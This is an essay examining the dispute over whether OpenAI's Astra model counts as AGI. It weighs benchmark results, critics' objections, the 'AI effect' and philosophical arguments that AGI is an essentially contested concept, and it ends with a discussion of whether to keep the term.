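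The Next Web's headline seems too harsh in suggesting that the higher score doesn't really belong to Astra. As ARC Prize describes it, the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the puzzles. It only improves the model's memory of its earlier reasoning, and people taking the test remember their own thoughts too. Unlike the reminders in SimpleToM, it doesn't supply part of the answer. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. For comparing Astra with a person, the 99.9% should probably get more weight. A definition of AGI would have to say whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its software.

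ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that Astra showed "meaningful progress" in generalisation but that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It warned against treating a saturated benchmark, or even a perfect score, as proof of AGI.

### Tests old and new

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The society runs a conference and a journal on the subject, so it has a stake in the term, though not in any particular model.

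The tests on its list reflect very different ideas of general intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. To pass the Lovelace test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from the system's design. For this test and the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

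Astra's results on newer tests were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, it scored 72.6%. Brockman had singled out Astra's control of a computer as particularly important, saying it could fill out forms and "zip through spreadsheets", often at superhuman speed. The OSWorld score suggests that it was not yet equally reliable across all such tasks. These figures date from September, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

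### What the critics said

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. His reply was more useful than most because he had published the tasks and the pass mark almost two years earlier, so he could not have chosen them to exclude Astra.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but he didn't name any, and one such failure would prove little about a system with such an unfamiliar pattern of abilities. He made a stronger point when he doubted that any single test could ever measure AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how well a system adapts to new problems and leaves out much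 of the rest of intelligence.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions themselves. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. But the lack of a stable definition undermines a confident denial as much as a confident claim, so it better supports withholding judgment.

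Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel is an unusually high standard for comparison. A machine that could do everything one AI expert can do, and do it faster, would meet several current definitions of AGI.

Introductory explainers use social understanding to distinguish AGI from present-day AI, but hardly anyone in this exchange appealed to it. Brockman talked about spreadsheets and puzzles, and Huang's brief announcement gave no reasons. Among the critics, Johnson came closest when she said that an economic definition favours productivity over "care, responsibility, democratic reasoning, and social knowledge", but she was objecting to what OpenAI had chosen to value, not offering evidence that Astra lacked social knowledge. Marcus's list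 includes understanding a film, but a system could pass without it. None of the critics in these reports cited a test of hints, beliefs or facial expressions, and published results for Astra on such tests are hard to find.

### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of the claim can reply that critics will always find something missing. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we do this to preserve a distinction between ourselves and machines. A Scientific American article gives the example of chess, which people treated as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it drew little attention. A friend of the article's author suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI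 humanlike, or even superhuman.

The friend is probably right, but people in 1995 would have been guessing from what such abilities imply in a human being. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but, as Chollet pointed out, not in a program. People who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned something about chess, and the same is true of the Winograd schemas. Hofstadter saw that people can be too quick to dismiss a machine's success, but also that a test can deserve to be dismissed, since he had foreseen that programs could beat the schemas without understanding.

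Critics can fairly reject a test that a machine has passed if they can name an ability the test failed to measure and show that systems can pass without it. Finding another task that machines can't yet do is not enough. Better still, critics can commit to their criteria in advance, as Marcus did.

The expectation that a truly intelligent machine would cope with people is old. In 1970, long before any computer beat a world chess champion, Minsky predicted machines that could tell jokes and play office politics. The particular tests have changed a great deal since then, but the social criterion doesn't seem to have been added later to keep machines from qualifying.

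Companies also change the standard for general intelligence, and Musser thinks they now do so for the opposite purpose. Researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas leading AI companies are trying to remove it. OpenAI has defined general intelligence first as outperforming people at most valuable work, then as a profit target in a contract, and then as a "spiritual concept". Critics who raise the standard may be protecting human pride, while companies that lower it, or make it too vague to fail, may be protecting their sales.

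### Why better evidence may not end the argument

Most of the people arguing in September accepted the published scores but disagreed about what to call a system that achieved them. At least three things could explain why that disagreement is so persistent.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are essentially contested. Competent people dispute their proper use without end because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. Calling a country democratic partly expresses approval, so more facts about its elections may not settle whether it deserves the name. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies this idea to AGI. Calling something intelligent is also a form of praise, intelligence has many parts, and rival groups use the word knowing that others disagree.

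To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Chollet's approach, the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the Levels of AGI did not. Under economic definitions, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones says of three of these approaches, "These are not three estimates of one quantity." One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't show that other judges would agree.

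AGI fits Gallie's theory only partly, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Gallie also required the rival groups to agree on a genuine example. For AGI the obvious candidate is the human mind, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that it is the only example.

Aguilera Briones also proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks the certification and who can change the definition later. These questions are useful for assessing the Microsoft contract. The two companies wrote the definition, and both had a financial stake in it. OpenAI certified whether it had been met, and at first nobody could check that certification. The companies could change the terms privately by mutual agreement, and did so twice in six months. This arrangement is normal for a contract between two firms, but it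 would be a poor way to set a standard for everyone else.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) focuses more on the choices that definitions conceal. It describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that combines a description with a value judgement, as "health" does. People who define AGI have to decide which abilities are worth including, and they often present this decision as a technical one. OpenAI's charter favours paid work. The Levels of AGI framework leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee is no harder to test than many mental tasks. The framework also ignores how a system works inside, which excludes consciousness from the definition.

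Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept these value judgements because no definition can avoid them. They want people to make the judgements openly and to give those whom the technology will affect a say. In their view, if only large companies promote their visions of AGI, whose values win will depend on power without legitimacy. Their argument applies directly to the social criterion. Whether a general AI has to be able to comfort someone depends partly on how much comforting matters, and the engineers who build the system have no special authority on that.

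But values don't make every verdict a matter of opinion. Health is a thick concept, yet doctors still agree on whether a leg is broken. Once someone has fixed the tasks, the people and the pass mark, whether a system passes is a question of fact. Hidden values explain why people choose different definitions, but they do less to explain why Brockman and Huang chose none.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, said in June 2026 that the term "artificial general intelligence" was clear from afar but blurs on approach. When the term caught on in the early 2000s, the available machines were programs like Deep Blue, and the imagined ones could do anything a person could. Nothing existed in between, so it hardly mattered whether "general" meant learning quickly, doing most jobs or understanding a joke. A system like Astra, which is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, meets some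 of these definitions and not others, so whether it counts as general now depends on which definition is used.

If the meaning of AGI has blurred only because current systems fall between the definitions, the dispute should fade once a system satisfies all of them, including the social ones. If AGI is essentially contested, people will go on arguing even then, perhaps about whether the system really understands or whether they want to give it the credit. The September dispute fits the first explanation fairly well, since most of the critics pointed to abilities that Astra lacked or that nobody had tested. But no improvement in behaviour would answer Searle's objection, so at least part of the argument will probably continue.

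### Keeping or dropping the word

The case for dropping the term "AGI" is that it causes trouble where precision matters. Johnson can't find a stable meaning to test, and OpenAI's chief executive calls the term irrelevant. A buyer learns less from hearing that Astra belongs to the "AGI era" than from one sentence about which tasks it completes and how often it fails. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement without the term, and the new version is easier to follow.

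Replacing "AGI" with a new word might not help for long. Siegler has written about the industry's "endless rebranding" from AI to AGI to superintelligence, and there will be the same pressure to stretch any term that attracts investors. "AGI" is also still useful for conveying that a system's breadth matters as well as its skill. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, people who talked about building real thinking machines were treated as nutcases. The term later gave such researchers a common name for their aim. A vague research aim, such as "curing cancer", can still be worth pursuing.

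It seems reasonable to keep "artificial general intelligence" as a name for the aim, but not to make rights, payments or legal duties depend on the term. The loose definition in the 2017 Senate bill did no harm because no duties followed from it. A law that did impose duties would need to specify the relevant abilities, the tests for them and an examiner who gains nothing from the result.

OpenAI can't easily drop the term "AGI", because its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Outsiders who want to hold the company to that promise need a more specific definition of AGI than a "spiritual concept".
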